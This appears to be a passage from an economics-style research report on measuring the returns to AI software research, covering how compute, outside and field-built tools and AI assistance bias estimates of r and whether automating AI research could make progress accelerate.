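Spending grows by 55% a year. Subtracting wage growth of 5% leaves 50%, which equals the growth in the number of people, so the estimated r is again 1.4. But the inputs grow by an average of 70% a year, which gives an r of 1.0. The 20-point difference in input growth equals compute's share of spending, one half, multiplied by the 40-point gap between wage growth and compute price growth.

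The match with the headcount estimate is expected if people's share of the budget stays constant. Total spending is then a fixed multiple of the wage bill, so dividing it by the wage gives the same multiple of the number of people. The resulting measure grows exactly as fast as headcount, even though it appears to include equipment.

American research as a whole comes fairly close to this. In Growiec and colleagues' data, research labour grew by 2.1% a year from 1968 to 2019, wage-deflated spending by about 2.5%, and research capital by 3.4%. Their capital series accumulates past research investment of all kinds, so it is only a rough measure of equipment. Even so, a simple weighted average of labour and capital grew faster than wage-deflated spending if capital's weight is above about 27%.

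Bloom and colleagues had good reasons to use this measure. They wanted to test whether a constant number of people can sustain constant growth, so they needed to measure input in people. They also justify dividing by wages with a model in which the economy produces a single good, used for consumption, machines and research. In such an economy, research equipment can't become cheaper relative to other goods. Compute has become much cheaper, so this justification doesn't apply to AI.

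For AI-derived tools the problem could be much larger. Chan and colleagues cite estimates that the price of a given level of language model performance has fallen 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the level, partly because of better hardware. At the low end, a lab with a constant AI bill could get nine times as much work of the same quality a year later, yet its wage-deflated spending on AI would have fallen slightly if wages rose.

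Some spending figures leave out compute. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, calculates spending on software research from an assumed 50,000 researchers at about $100,000 each. Dividing such a figure by the wage only gives back the number of researchers.

Measuring research input by spending can also make r look too low. Erdil and colleagues warn that when a field already spends heavily, additional money partly pushes up prices, so doubling the budget doesn't double the research. *GATE* assumes that 1% more money yields only about 0.35% more labour input. Dividing spending by a general graduate wage doesn't remove this effect if AI researchers' salaries rise faster than those of other graduates.

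### Weighting each input by its cost

Cunningham and colleagues propose measuring the growth of each input separately and weighting it by its share of research spending:

g_R = S_L · g_L + S_E · g_E + S_K · g_K

Here S is a share of spending, L is people, E is compute used in experiments, and K is compute used to run AI models that do research. In the example with people and experimental compute, this gives the correct 70%. Dividing total spending by an index of all input prices would give the same result, but they note that no existing price index suits AI research.

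The weights should be elasticities, the percentage by which research input rises when one ingredient rises by 1%. Nobody observes these directly, but cost shares can stand in for them if a lab spends well. Suppose a lab spends $60 million on people and $40 million on compute. If one more dollar of compute produced more research than one more dollar of salary, the lab could gain by moving money from salaries to compute until an extra dollar added the same amount of research either way.

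At that point, 1% more people costs $600,000 and 1% more compute costs $400,000. Since a dollar buys the same amount of extra research either way, the extra people contribute one and a half times as much as the extra compute. R is scaled to rise by 1% when both inputs rise by 1%, so the extra people must raise it by 0.6% and the extra compute by 0.4%, the same as their shares of the cost.

Elasticities also help to separate two meanings of r: the returns to research labour with compute held roughly constant, and the returns to all inputs together. Chan and colleagues use the first, and note that it is lower than the second. In the example with equal spending on people and compute, the returns to all inputs are 1.0, but doubling only the number of people produces half a doubling of software efficiency. The headcount estimate of 1.4 is too high for either meaning, because it attributes the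 effect of growing compute to people.

The cost-share method can fail in several ways. A lab may be unable to buy chips or hire people as fast as it would like, so an extra dollar is worth more in one use than in another. Cunningham and colleagues argue that the shares are still informative in such cases because they reflect what the lab believes each input is worth. But the lab could be badly wrong about a new input such as AI labour.

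Accounting gaps also distort the weights. Economists make a similar assumption when they use labour's share of national income as its elasticity. Erdil and colleagues warn that this can bias results if the data omit some forms of pay or some important inputs. The same problem could easily arise at a lab that pays researchers partly in company shares.

Cost shares can also change. Growiec and colleagues estimate that when the price of research capital falls by 1% relative to labour, the ratio of capital to labour rises by only 0.7 to 0.8%. Capital's share of spending therefore falls as capital gets cheaper relative to labour. If AI research works the same way, weights from one year would be wrong for another. The existing evidence on how easily compute can replace labour in AI research is inconclusive, according to Cunningham and colleagues.

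Cost shares measure only the value of having more of an input, so they miss improvements in free tools. PyTorch costs a lab nothing to license, so its share of spending, and therefore its weight, is zero. A lab that already has PyTorch gains nothing from another copy, but it does gain when PyTorch gets better. Omitting the improvement does little harm if the field built the tool, because the tool's effect belongs in β as long as it improves in step with A. If the free tool comes from outside the field, as a general-purpose compiler does, its improvement is missing from R and the estimated r is too high.

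Cost-weighting also leaves out part of the contribution of AI models. When Cunningham and colleagues measure the growth of research input, K is the amount of compute that runs the models, and they account for the models' quality only in a later step. Suppose K makes up 10% of spending and the amount of useful research each unit of it does doubles every year. If the other growth rates still average 70%, the true growth of input is about 77% and r is 0.91 instead of 1.0.

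The same reasoning roughly indicates how large the feedback strength, τ, can be. If 1% better software gets 1% more research work out of the same compute, τ equals the share of research spending that goes to running AI models. A feedback strength of 0.3 would then require a share of about 30%. The required share could be lower if better software raises the value of AI labour more than proportionally, or if labs still spend less on AI labour than it is worth.

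### The direction of each bias

Each cell shows how the estimated r compares with the true value when input prices and headcounts are otherwise accurate.

| Kind of tool | People only | Spending divided by wages | Cost-weighted input growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside | Too high if tools improve | Too high if tools are free and improving, or if their price falls relative to wages | Too high for free tools that improve; about right for faster chips if compute is in operations |
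| Field-built | No bias if tools improve in step with A, because β includes their net effect; too high if they improve independently | Same as for people only | Same as for people only |
| AI-derived | Too high; the true value is r_h / (1 + τ · r_h) | Too high, because it misses better quality and lower prices | Too high, but usually by less, because it includes the amount of compute but not better quality |

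## How do the published estimates treat tools, and can their data separate them?

Most published estimates of r count researchers or their papers and leave out the equipment they used. The largest omission is compute for experiments, so these estimates probably overstate the return to all research input. Two recent estimates that count compute directly are about 1. But the historical data can't separate the contributions of people, compute and better tools to past progress, because all three grew together.

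### Estimates for five fields of software

Much of the later work builds on Erdil and colleagues, who estimated r for five kinds of software. Two of them, computer vision and reinforcement learning (in which a program learns by trial and error), belong to AI. The other three are linear programming, SAT solvers, and the chess program Stockfish. Linear programming finds the best plan, such as the cheapest delivery schedule, under fixed constraints. SAT solvers check whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once.

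For each field except chess, they had only one figure for output, the average time efficiency took to double. For input, they counted the people who had published relevant papers, using OpenAlex, a database of scholarly publications. One data point gives little information about r, so they started from a deliberately vague assumption, with a median of 1 and a 90% range from 0.03 to 37, and updated it using the observed rate of progress.

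| Field | Period | Time for efficiency to double | Median r | 90% interval | r from dividing growth rates | Yearly growth in uncounted tools that would make r equal 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer vision | 2012–2022 | 9 months | 1.44 | 0.82–2.42 | 1.45 | 29% |
| Reinforcement learning | 2015–2019 | 11 months | 1.58 | 0.46–3.67 | 1.66 | 30% |
| SAT solvers | 1997–2018 | 2 years | 3.54 | 1.28–6.90 | 4.17 | 26% |
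| Linear programming | 1998–2018 | 6.3 years | 1.08 | 0.25–3.10 | 1.51 | 4% |

The last column is calculated from the doubling times and the r in the column before it, using logarithmic growth rates. In computer vision, efficiency grew by 92% a year and the number of authors by about 64%. If outside tools had also raised each author's output by 29% a year, total research input would have grown as fast as efficiency, and r would be 1.

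Growth in compute alone could have had this effect. The training compute of notable models has grown by about 150% a year. If experimental compute in computer vision grew as fast, a 1% increase in it would have needed to raise research output by only about 0.2%. Frameworks such as TensorFlow and PyTorch also spread in these years, but they bias the estimate only if their improvement did not track the field's progress. AI models did almost no research at the time.

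For reinforcement learning, the output measure is the number of trials a program needs to learn a task, not the amount of compute it uses. A method can often save trials by doing more calculation on each one, so faster chips may have raised measured output directly as well as by helping researchers, and both effects push r up.

The high value for SAT solvers rests on weak data. Erdil and colleagues derived the two-year doubling time by combining a study's statement that better algorithms had mattered at least as much as better hardware with the traditional two-year doubling of hardware performance. The number of authors grew by only about 8% a year, so a modest error in either growth rate changes r considerably. The interval for SAT solvers is the only one of the four that lies entirely above 1, although Epoch AI's summary describes none of the four results as statistically significant.

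For linear programming, the estimate would fall to 1 if outside tools had raised researchers' output by 4% a year. Given how much processors improved between 1998 and 2018, the true value could easily be below 1.

### Chess as the best-documented case

Stockfish developers test each proposed change on a shared platform called Fishtest, which publishes the number of tests completed each day. They also measure how much stronger each new version is. Erdil and colleagues therefore had 255 measurements of efficiency between 2013 and 2024 and a daily series for research input. They estimate r at 0.83 with a standard error of 0.15, which doesn't rule out a value above 1. Epoch AI gives this result more weight than the other four because the data are much better.

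The number of tests, unlike a count of authors, reflects the computing power that let developers run more tests, but it doesn't reflect tools that helped them think of better changes. It also leaves out research done elsewhere. In 2020 Stockfish adopted a small neural network for judging positions, and its efficiency jumped. The number of chess tests doesn't account for the research that made neural networks practical, which raises the estimate of r.

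In the chess data, the estimate of r depends even more on the statistical method than on the input measure, so these data don't show that r falls below 1 whenever the input measure includes compute. Dividing Stockfish's efficiency growth of 55% a year by the 23% annual growth in the number of tests gives an r of 2.4, almost three times the estimate from the full series. Simple division assumes steady growth, but neither series grew steadily. In the other fields the two methods mostly agree, but with one data point there was little for the better method to correct.

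### Estimates for current AI research

Eth and Davidson adjust estimates of this kind to a range of about 1 to 4, then lower it to about 0.5 to 2 for a future in which compute stops growing. The lower range allows for the possibility that growing compute produced some of the progress credited to people when research input is measured by headcount.

The newest estimate comes from *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026), which measures how quickly AI models become cheaper to run at a fixed level of performance, because this determines how many AI researchers a given stock of chips can support. Four pooled sources show this efficiency growing by 0.92 log units a year, while staff numbers at leading AI companies grew by 0.86. The ratio of the two, r, is 1.07, with a 95% interval from 0.45 to 2.52.

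The model leaves out experimental compute, and Tadepalli acknowledges that compute and AI inputs also grew during the years studied. Suppose experimental compute tripled each year, which is growth of 1.10 in the same terms. If people and compute contributed equally, research input grew by 0.98 a year and r is 0.94. If compute contributed two-thirds, r is 0.90. These changes are small compared with the interval, but they move the central estimate below 1.

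Tadepalli also calculates which measurements would most reduce uncertainty about whether AI progress could accelerate by itself. Knowing the growth of efficiency would remove 45% of that uncertainty, while knowing the growth of research input would remove 11%. The 11% figure probably understates the importance of input, because the range Tadepalli tests for input growth, 0.64 to 1.15 a year, reflects uncertainty about staff numbers but not about compute or tools that the count leaves out.

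Cunningham and colleagues include compute and estimate an r of 1. They assume that software efficiency, staff and experimental compute all tripled each year. Because staff and compute grew at the same rate, their unknown shares of spending don't affect the result. The measured input therefore includes faster chips but not improvements in free outside software. Their definition of research input also covers the compute that labs use to run AI models for research. Including it in this calculation would lower r, but they leave it out because its share of spending was probably still low.

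The round number is quite uncertain. The same paper cites estimates that staff grows between twofold and threefold a year. If staff doubled each year and had half the weight, r would be about 1.2. If efficiency grew tenfold a year, which is Epoch AI's newer estimate for training and post-training together, r would be about 2.1.

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill (2025) counted published papers instead of authors. In Tadepalli's comparison of published values, their r is 1.89 for language models and 1.26 for computer vision. They point out that language models use ideas from other fields, such as residual connections, which are shortcuts between a network's layers that became common in computer vision. A count of language-model papers leaves out the people who developed such ideas. If that count grew faster than research in the wider field, the estimated r is too low, which is the opposite of the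 error from omitting compute.

Ho and Whitfill's second estimate does count compute. They combined OpenAI's staff, which grew by 0.85 a year in logarithmic terms after late 2022, with its spending on compute, which grew by 1.3, and gave compute about two-thirds of the weight. With software efficiency growing by 1.1 a year, r is about 0.96.

| Source | Research input counted | Central r | Range | Largest tool left out |
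|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and Whitfill, language models | Papers | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 | Experimental compute |
| Ho and Whitfill, computer vision | Papers | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 | Experimental compute |
| Ho and Whitfill, OpenAI | Staff and compute | 0.96 | None given | AI models doing research |
| Tadepalli | Staff at AI companies | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 | Experimental compute |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Staff and experimental compute | 1 | None given | AI models doing research |

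### Compute also raises measured output

Besides being a missing research input, compute can inflate measured algorithmic progress, because some methods save more compute in larger training runs. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* has the best evidence for this. In its experiments, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a better one. At 2017 compute budgets, the LSTM needed about 77 times as much.

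By 2023 budgets had grown enormously, and the paper extrapolates the advantage of an early version of the Transformer to 352 times. That version had become several times more valuable without anyone improving it. A second scale-dependent change, a better balance between model size and the amount of training data, contributed a further factor of 3.7. Together these two changes account for 88% of the efficiency gains in the reconstruction, measured in logarithms. Everything else contributed a combined factor of about 2.6 over 11 years.

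Tadepalli includes that remainder as one of the four sources for efficiency growth. It comes to 0.09 a year, compared with 0.92 to 1.17 for the other three. Dividing it by staff growth would give an r of about 0.1, so r for the same workforce can be near 1 or near zero, depending on how much of the measured progress would have happened without growing compute.

The very low figure is probably an underestimate. People had to invent the Transformer, and it outperformed an LSTM even in small experiments. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest that researchers may have looked for methods that work well at large scale because they expected budgets to grow. With a fixed budget, they might have found more improvements suited to it, but no period in the past record shows how many.

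Scale dependence also makes software efficiency harder to define. A Transformer gains efficiency relative to an LSTM every year that budgets grow, but not relative to another Transformer of the same design. Analysts who choose different baselines will therefore measure different growth rates for A, and so different values of r.

The large estimates of progress face a related statistical problem. Better methods and larger budgets arrived at the same time, so an analysis of past models can easily attribute the effect of one to the other. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites an argument by Whitfill that correcting for this may shrink the estimated 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023 by a factor of about ten. Spread over 11 years, this correction would lower the growth rate of A, and any r calculated from it, by a little under a quarter.

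### Can researchers make up for missing compute?

The effect of omitting compute on forecasts depends on whether more research labour can replace compute. Researchers with little compute may be able to design smaller and better experiments, or they may reach a point where they can only learn whether an idea works by running it on a large model.

Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), which is roughly the percentage by which labs raise compute per employee when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute. If σ is above 1, labor and compute are substitutes. If it is below 1, they are complements, and a shortage of one limits the usefulness of the other.

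Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, derive what each case means for full automation with a fixed stock of chips:

- If σ is above 1, software progress accelerates when r is above 1, as in the simple model.
- If σ is exactly 1, the weight of labour in research matters too. When labour and compute contribute equally, r must exceed 2. When compute contributes two-thirds, r must exceed 3.
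- If σ is below 1, compute eventually limits progress however many AI researchers there are. Progress can then accelerate only if each improvement makes the next one easier to find, which would also allow acceleration with a fixed number of human researchers.

Among the median estimates in this section, only the poorly supported one for SAT solvers exceeds 3.

To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They compared changes in compute per employee with changes in wages relative to the rental price of GPUs. Their main estimate of σ is 2.58, which would make labour and compute strong substitutes. The companies shifted heavily towards compute as it became much cheaper relative to staff.

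Their other calculation measures compute by the number of experiments a lab could run at the size of its largest models. Those models grew so quickly that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages, even though each operation became cheaper. This version gives a σ of −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. A σ of zero would mean that adding researchers is useless unless the lab also runs more large experiments.

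The two answers differ because they assume different things about what research needs, and the data can't show which assumption is right. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive for a similar reason. They say it is unclear whether researchers need more experimental compute as final training runs get larger.

There is also very little data on research compute. Whitfill and Wu relied on one report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and they applied this ratio to every company and year. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. Using the wrong ratio matters little if the true ratio stayed constant, but nobody knows whether it did.

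The assumption that research compute is always a third of training compute is especially damaging to the calculation based on large experiments, because it means the number of large experiments a lab can run never changes. Research compute then adds no information, since the calculation already includes training compute as a separate variable. The calculation is left comparing staff numbers with relative prices at a given level of training compute. Whitfill and Wu warn that this estimate could be badly wrong.

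They also assume that AI models contributed no research labour before 2025. They consider this safe up to 2023 and borderline for 2024, and leaving out 2024 doesn't change the overall pattern. Their result therefore covers only people and compute, and it may not apply to AI researchers, who might design experiments differently.

### Why past data cannot separate the contributions

Better measurements of each input would help, but they wouldn't solve the main problem. In an invented example, people grow by 50% a year, compute by 90%, the quality of outside tools by 10% and software efficiency by 70%. Let a, b and c be the percentages by which the growth rate of efficiency rises when people, compute and tools each increase by 1%. Under steady growth, the law of motion requires that

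β × 70 = a × 50 + b × 90 + c × 10

This is one equation with four unknowns, and many combinations satisfy it.

| What drove progress | a | b | c | β | Return to people alone, a/β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.71 | 1.40 |
| People and better outside tools | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.86 | 1.17 |
| People and compute | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| All three | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.14 | 0.44 |

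Each row fits the history perfectly, but their forecasts differ. If AI systems took over human researchers' work while compute and outside tools stayed fixed, progress would speed up in the first two rows and slow down in the others. Tools the field builds for itself add another unknown, because β combines their benefit with the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

More years of data don't help much if everything keeps growing smoothly. Erdil and colleagues show this with data for the American economy from 1948 to 2014, in which the logarithms of productivity and of the number of researchers have a correlation of 0.974. This makes it very hard to tell whether progress slowed because ideas became harder to find or because extra researchers added little. For separating these two effects, the 66 yearly observations are only about as informative as three independent ones.

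They could not rule out, at the usual standards of statistical significance, that the number of researchers had no effect on productivity, though almost nobody believes that research had no effect. If 66 years of data can't clearly show the effect of the main input, ten years of AI data are unlikely to show the separate effect of a compiler or a software library. There is also no yearly index of tool quality to put into the equation.

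The chess data are more informative because the number of tests went up and down while efficiency kept improving. Erdil and colleagues could therefore estimate λ and β separately, at 0.39 and 0.48. But progress may also affect the number of tests, since developers may run more of them after someone discovers a promising method. Economists usually deal with this problem by finding an event that affected progress only by changing research effort. Erdil and colleagues looked for one in chess but found none that was convincing and had enough data.

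### Experiments that could separate them

An experimenter can change one input while holding the others fixed, which didn't happen in the historical data. Ho and Whitfill propose three kinds of experiment for this reason. One would give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how much they improve the software. Another would test whether methods that work in small training runs also work in large ones. The third would measure how much software progress comes from better training data.

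Of these, randomly assigning compute budgets would best isolate a tool's effect. If teams with twice the compute find 30% more improvements, an analyst can estimate b directly, without knowing how compute and staff grew in the past. Cunningham and colleagues suggest varying the amount of labour as well, which would also show how easily one can replace the other. Because this would be expensive, they suggest two cheaper options. Labs could run the experiment with AI agents instead of people, or ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

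The version with AI agents would be the easiest to repeat many times, but it would measure how AI labour combines with compute. That is arguably more useful for forecasting automated research, but it would do less to correct past estimates of r, which concern human researchers. A survey of managers would cover human research but depend on their guesses about situations they may never have experienced.

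For AI-derived tools, Cunningham and colleagues want a randomised trial that measures how much a more capable model raises research productivity. A trial comparing two generations of model would come close to measuring the feedback strength if it counted finished research results and not just lines of code.

None of these designs isolates the effect of a tool that the field itself built, such as PyTorch. That would require giving similar teams the same problem and compute, but restricting some to software from an earlier year. Few good researchers would agree to work that way for long. AI agents could be used instead, but they would have learned from their training data which methods eventually succeeded, so they could skip much of the search that the older tools made slow.

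As of September 2026, randomised trials of compute and labour are still among the evidence Cunningham and colleagues want to see, and no lab appears to have published one. The experiments in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* come closest to the proposed tests of scale. They compared methods under controlled conditions, but their largest network had about 29 million parameters, far fewer than a leading model. They did not test the effect of better data. The paper cites an estimate that better data gives at most a threefold gain, but leaves it out of its totals as too uncertain.

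## Does adding AI researchers to a past estimate count the same feedback twice?

Epoch AI's *parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains that forecasters usually use past growth rates to infer whether progress will keep accelerating once better software multiplies research input. But if AI models contributed to past progress, this method counts some of their help twice, once in the measured returns and again as new labour.

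The double count is probably small in estimates from older data, including the widely used estimate of 1.4 from computer vision, because AI models did so little of the research. It is more serious in estimates from recent data. Leaving out growth in compute causes a larger error in both, but that is a separate mistake from double counting.

### What becomes of each kind of tool

Tools the field has built for itself would still be useful after full automation. An AI system testing a new kind of network could write it in PyTorch and let the software compute the derivatives, as a person would. The exponent β already includes the net effect of such tools. If AI systems keep improving the tools as people did, β stays the same, and adding AI labour to the estimate doesn't count the feedback from tools twice.

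Outside tools may stop improving, and a forecast that holds compute fixed assumes that chips do. If outside tools stop improving, progress accelerates only when the headcount estimate r_h exceeds 1 + g_Z/g_L, where g_Z and g_L are the past growth rates of outside tools and of the number of people. Suppose software grew by 70% a year, the number of people by 50% and outside tools by 30%. The headcount estimate is then 70/50 = 1.4, which is below the threshold of 1 + 30/50 = 1.6, so progress slows down.

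If the outside tools in the same example kept improving at 30% a year, software growth under full automation would settle at about 210% a year, three times its old rate. That would be a large change, though it would depend on an outside input and so would not be self-sustaining acceleration.

Outside tools could also become part of the feedback loop. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, 2026) model research sectors that help one another and an economy that funds them. In their simple simulation, fully automating software research and automating just 5% of the work in other sectors produces infinite growth within six years.

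Adding AI researchers to a past estimate can count feedback twice only when that feedback comes from AI-derived tools. Under full automation, the AI that used to assist researchers does the research itself, so its past contribution and its future labour are the same feedback.

### When the assistant becomes the researcher

In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) sets AI labour equal to compute multiplied by software efficiency, and notes that this assumes AI does all the work. The following derivation comparing this case with the past is this report's own.

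In the past, research input was L · A^τ, where L is the number of people and τ is the feedback strength of AI-derived tools. Under steady growth, the law of motion then gives

β/λ = 1/r_h + τ

After full automation with fixed compute, let research input be proportional to A^κ. Here κ (kappa) is the new feedback strength, the percentage by which 1% better software raises the output of the whole AI workforce. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λκ − β), so progress accelerates if κ is larger than β/λ. Combining the two results gives the condition

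κ − τ > 1/r_h

Past growth already benefited from the old feedback, so only the increase in feedback strength counts as new. A forecaster who ignores τ treats all of κ as new.

| AI-derived tools after full automation | κ | Condition for acceleration | If r_h is 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their effect continues on top of AI labour | 1 + τ | r_h > 1 | Accelerates whatever τ is |
| AI labour absorbs them | 1 | r_h > 1/(1 − τ) | Accelerates only if τ is below 0.29 |

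Absorption is the more reasonable assumption. A coding assistant helps a person because the model does part of the work. When the model does all the work, the forecast already counts that help as labour. An AI researcher could pass some coding to another model, but both would run on the same fixed stock of chips, so the forecast counts the second model's work too.

A better reason why κ might exceed 1 is that improved software can make each AI researcher more capable, as well as allowing more of them to run. For this reason, Ord considers the version with only more copies something of a lower bound. Tom Davidson and Thomas Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Forethought, 2025) estimates that doubling training efficiency, and using the gain to train a better model, is worth about two doublings in the number of copies. Small machine-learning experiments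 point to 1.7 doublings, and studies of human productivity point to 2.5.

If κ is 2, an estimate of 1.4 would pass the test unless τ were above 1.29, a value no one would claim for the past. But if developers used better software only to run more copies, κ could be as low as 0.5, because Forethought calculates that a fourfold gain in training efficiency makes models only two to four times cheaper to run. The same estimate would then fail even if τ were zero. The result therefore depends much more on how software gains turn into AI labour than on any plausible double count in the older data.

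### Could AI tools have had such a large effect?

The estimate of 1.4 covers 2012 to 2022, when the efficiency of computer vision doubled about every nine months. That is just over 13 doublings, or about a 10,000-fold gain. At a feedback strength of 0.29, AI-derived tools would have made each researcher about 14 times (10,000 to the power 0.29) as productive by the end of the decade as at the start.

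This is implausible. For most of those years, AI contributed to research through narrow methods such as architecture search, and people did nearly everything else. GitHub Copilot, an early coding assistant, was not released until 2021. Several AI researchers told Eth and Davidson that it roughly doubled their productivity while programming. This evidence is anecdotal, but it is useful as a generous upper estimate.

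Suppose that vision researchers spent half their time programming, and that by 2022 they all used such an assistant and programmed twice as fast. Each would finish the same work in three-quarters of the time, so output would rise by a third. Spread over the decade, that rise gives a τ of about 0.03 and lowers r from 1.4 to 1.34. Even if AI had doubled the speed of all research work by 2022, τ would be only 0.075 and r would be 1.27.

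Growth in compute per researcher could more easily have produced a fourteenfold gain. If experimental compute in vision grew about 4.5-fold a year, as the training compute of notable models did, compute per researcher rose about 5,000-fold over the decade. In that case, r would fall to 1 if each doubling of compute per researcher raised a researcher's output by only 24%. Nobody knows the true figure, but 24% is a modest gain for a field that depends so heavily on experiments.

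Eth and Davidson give reasons why fixed compute might limit progress less than this. Better software reduces the compute each experiment needs, and researchers can sometimes predict the results of large runs from small ones. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its compute. AI researchers might also choose work that needs few large experiments, such as better prompting. These arguments are reasonable, but they concern what AI researchers could do in future and don't show how much compute contributed between 2012 and 2022.

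Double counting is harder to dismiss in newer estimates. If κ is 1, the r of 1.07 that Tadepalli calculates from staff numbers fails the absorption test once τ exceeds about 0.07. To reach that threshold, AI-derived tools would have needed to raise staff productivity by only about 6% a year, which is quite plausible for recent years. The correction is small compared with the other uncertainty in the estimate, but enough to move the central value below 1.

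### Keeping the two kinds of feedback apart

Cunningham and colleagues avoid the double count in principle by measuring two kinds of feedback separately and then adding them. In their model, software progress accelerates by itself if

self-feedback + capability feedback > 1

Self-feedback is the percentage by which the absolute speed of improvement rises when software gets 1% better and research input stays the same. It equals 1 − β in the law of motion, and it includes both the benefit of tools the field has built and the growing scarcity of easy ideas. It is well below 1 in traditional industries.

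In capability feedback, better software makes AI models more capable, and more capable models speed up research. The strength of this loop is the product of the strengths of its steps, so one weak step weakens the whole loop. In the notation above, capability feedback is λ × τ in the past and λ × κ after full automation.

The sum is correct only if the self-feedback term excludes help from AI models. A headcount estimate doesn't meet this condition because it attributes past help from AI models to the stock of software. The table shows a case with λ = 0.7, r_h = 1.4, τ = 0.35 and κ = 1, where τ is deliberately high to make the error visible.

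| How the analyst measures past research input | Self-feedback | Capability feedback after full automation | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| People only | 0.50 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| People and AI-derived tools | 0.26 | 0.70 | 0.96 |

The prediction is acceleration in the first row and a slowdown in the second. The difference of 0.24 is the past help from AI models, which is counted twice in the first row, once as self-feedback and again as part of the new AI labour.

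To apply the condition to data, Cunningham and colleagues rewrite it as three factors whose product must exceed 1: the returns to research, the effect of more capable models on research input, and the effect of better software on capability. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one scale. If the returns to research are 1, a model that scores one point higher must raise research input by at least 15% for progress to accelerate by itself. They estimate that the increase per point in the recent past was roughly 9%.

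Their figure of 1 for returns leaves out the compute that runs AI models for research. This omission would cause a larger error in an estimate from 2026 data than it does with their 2024 figure for software growth. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. If counting that input lowered the returns from 1 to 0.8, the threshold would rise from 15% to 19%.

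### What a single measure of research input assumes

Cunningham and colleagues use a single measure of research input, which assumes that the same β applies to AI researchers and people. If AI researchers ran out of good ideas sooner than an equally productive group of people, the historical estimate would overstate their returns, even with no double counting. If they could find ideas that people overlook, it would understate their returns.

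It also assumes that better AI researchers are interchangeable with more of them. Cunningham and colleagues suggest multiplying the compute that runs the models by capability raised to a power. Older research on the trade-off between training a better model and running it for longer implies that one extra point on the capabilities index is equivalent to 15 to 30% more copies. Together with their estimate of how software affects capability, this implies that 1% better software is equivalent to about 1 to 2% more copies, which is close to Forethought's figure.

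Experimental compute makes the condition stricter, because more or better AI researchers improve only part of the research input. Under the cost-share method, that part equals the share of research spending that goes to running AI models. If returns to all inputs are 1 and software gains are worth twice as many copies, the share must exceed about half for progress to accelerate. If they are worth only as many copies, even a share of 100% is not quite enough. The share could rise a lot as AI takes over the work of researchers, but labs publish almost no data on it.

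Tadepalli divides AI research into tasks that AI can do and tasks that still need people, rejecting the idea that quantity can always replace quality. Under a single measure of research, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. In Tadepalli's account, AI progress increases the share of tasks that AI can do and lowers the compute needed for each one. Because the tasks depend on one another, the slower of these two kinds of progress eventually determines the overall pace.

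Each kind has its own returns, and both must exceed 1 for progress to accelerate by itself. Tadepalli estimates returns of 3.45 for the share of tasks, with an interval from 0.60 to 8.22, and 1.07 for efficiency. Both exceed 1 in 49% of simulations, and efficiency has the lower returns in 80%.

This model describes partial automation better than a single measure does, but it still counts the same feedback twice. Both returns are growth rates divided by the growth of research input, so leaving AI's past help out of that input inflates both by the same proportion. The conclusion drawn from the estimate of 3.45 could hold even after a large correction, but a small one could change the conclusion drawn from the estimate of 1.07.

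### Does a forecast's starting pace already include AI help?

Double counting can also affect the estimated initial speed-up from full automation. Forethought's model starts when full automation is reached. It holds compute fixed and makes AI labour proportional to the level of software. At the model's central values, labour and experimental compute have equal weight in research. The results depend mainly on the initial speed-up, the returns to research and how far software can improve before it reaches its limits.

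For the returns, Forethought starts from the computer vision estimate and adjusts it in steps.

| Reason for the adjustment | Median r after it |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate from computer vision | 1.4 |
| Better software also makes AI researchers more capable | 2.8 |
| Post-training methods such as fine-tuning add further gains | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger hardware to design new methods for | 1.7 |
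| Ideas are harder to find by the time full automation arrives | 1.2 |

An error in the first figure changes the final value by the same proportion. The Copilot example would lower the final value from 1.2 to about 1.15, which is a small change compared with the range of 0.4 to 3.6.

The reduction from 4 to 3 for experimental compute matters much more. The model weights labour and compute equally, so a cut of a quarter is correct if the relevant compute grew a third as fast as the number of researchers. If it grew as fast as the number of researchers, the cut should be a half, and the same later steps would give a final r of about 0.8. Forethought defends the smaller cut by arguing that the most valuable experiments are about as large as the leading models. Since those models grew along with compute, labs could not run many more such experiments. The argument is plausible, but the forecast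 of acceleration depends on it.

The initial speed-up is the pace of software progress just after full automation divided by the average pace from 2020 to 2024. Forethought imagines replacing each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI systems that think 30 times as fast, which raises research labour 900-fold. In a simple version of the model, the extra researchers make software progress 2.8 times faster and their extra speed makes it 5.5 times faster, which multiply to about 15. A survey of five researchers implied a speed-up of 10 or 28, depending on how the interviewers asked the question.

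Forethought lowers its median to 8, with a range from 2 to 32, partly because these methods "may be too aggressive". Less capable AI systems may speed up progress before full automation and find the easy improvements first, leaving less for their successors to add. This reasoning is mainly about AI systems between now and full automation, but the pace from 2020 to 2024 may also include some help from AI. If it does, the 900-fold increase is too large, because each new AI system replaces only part of the output of a person with an AI assistant.

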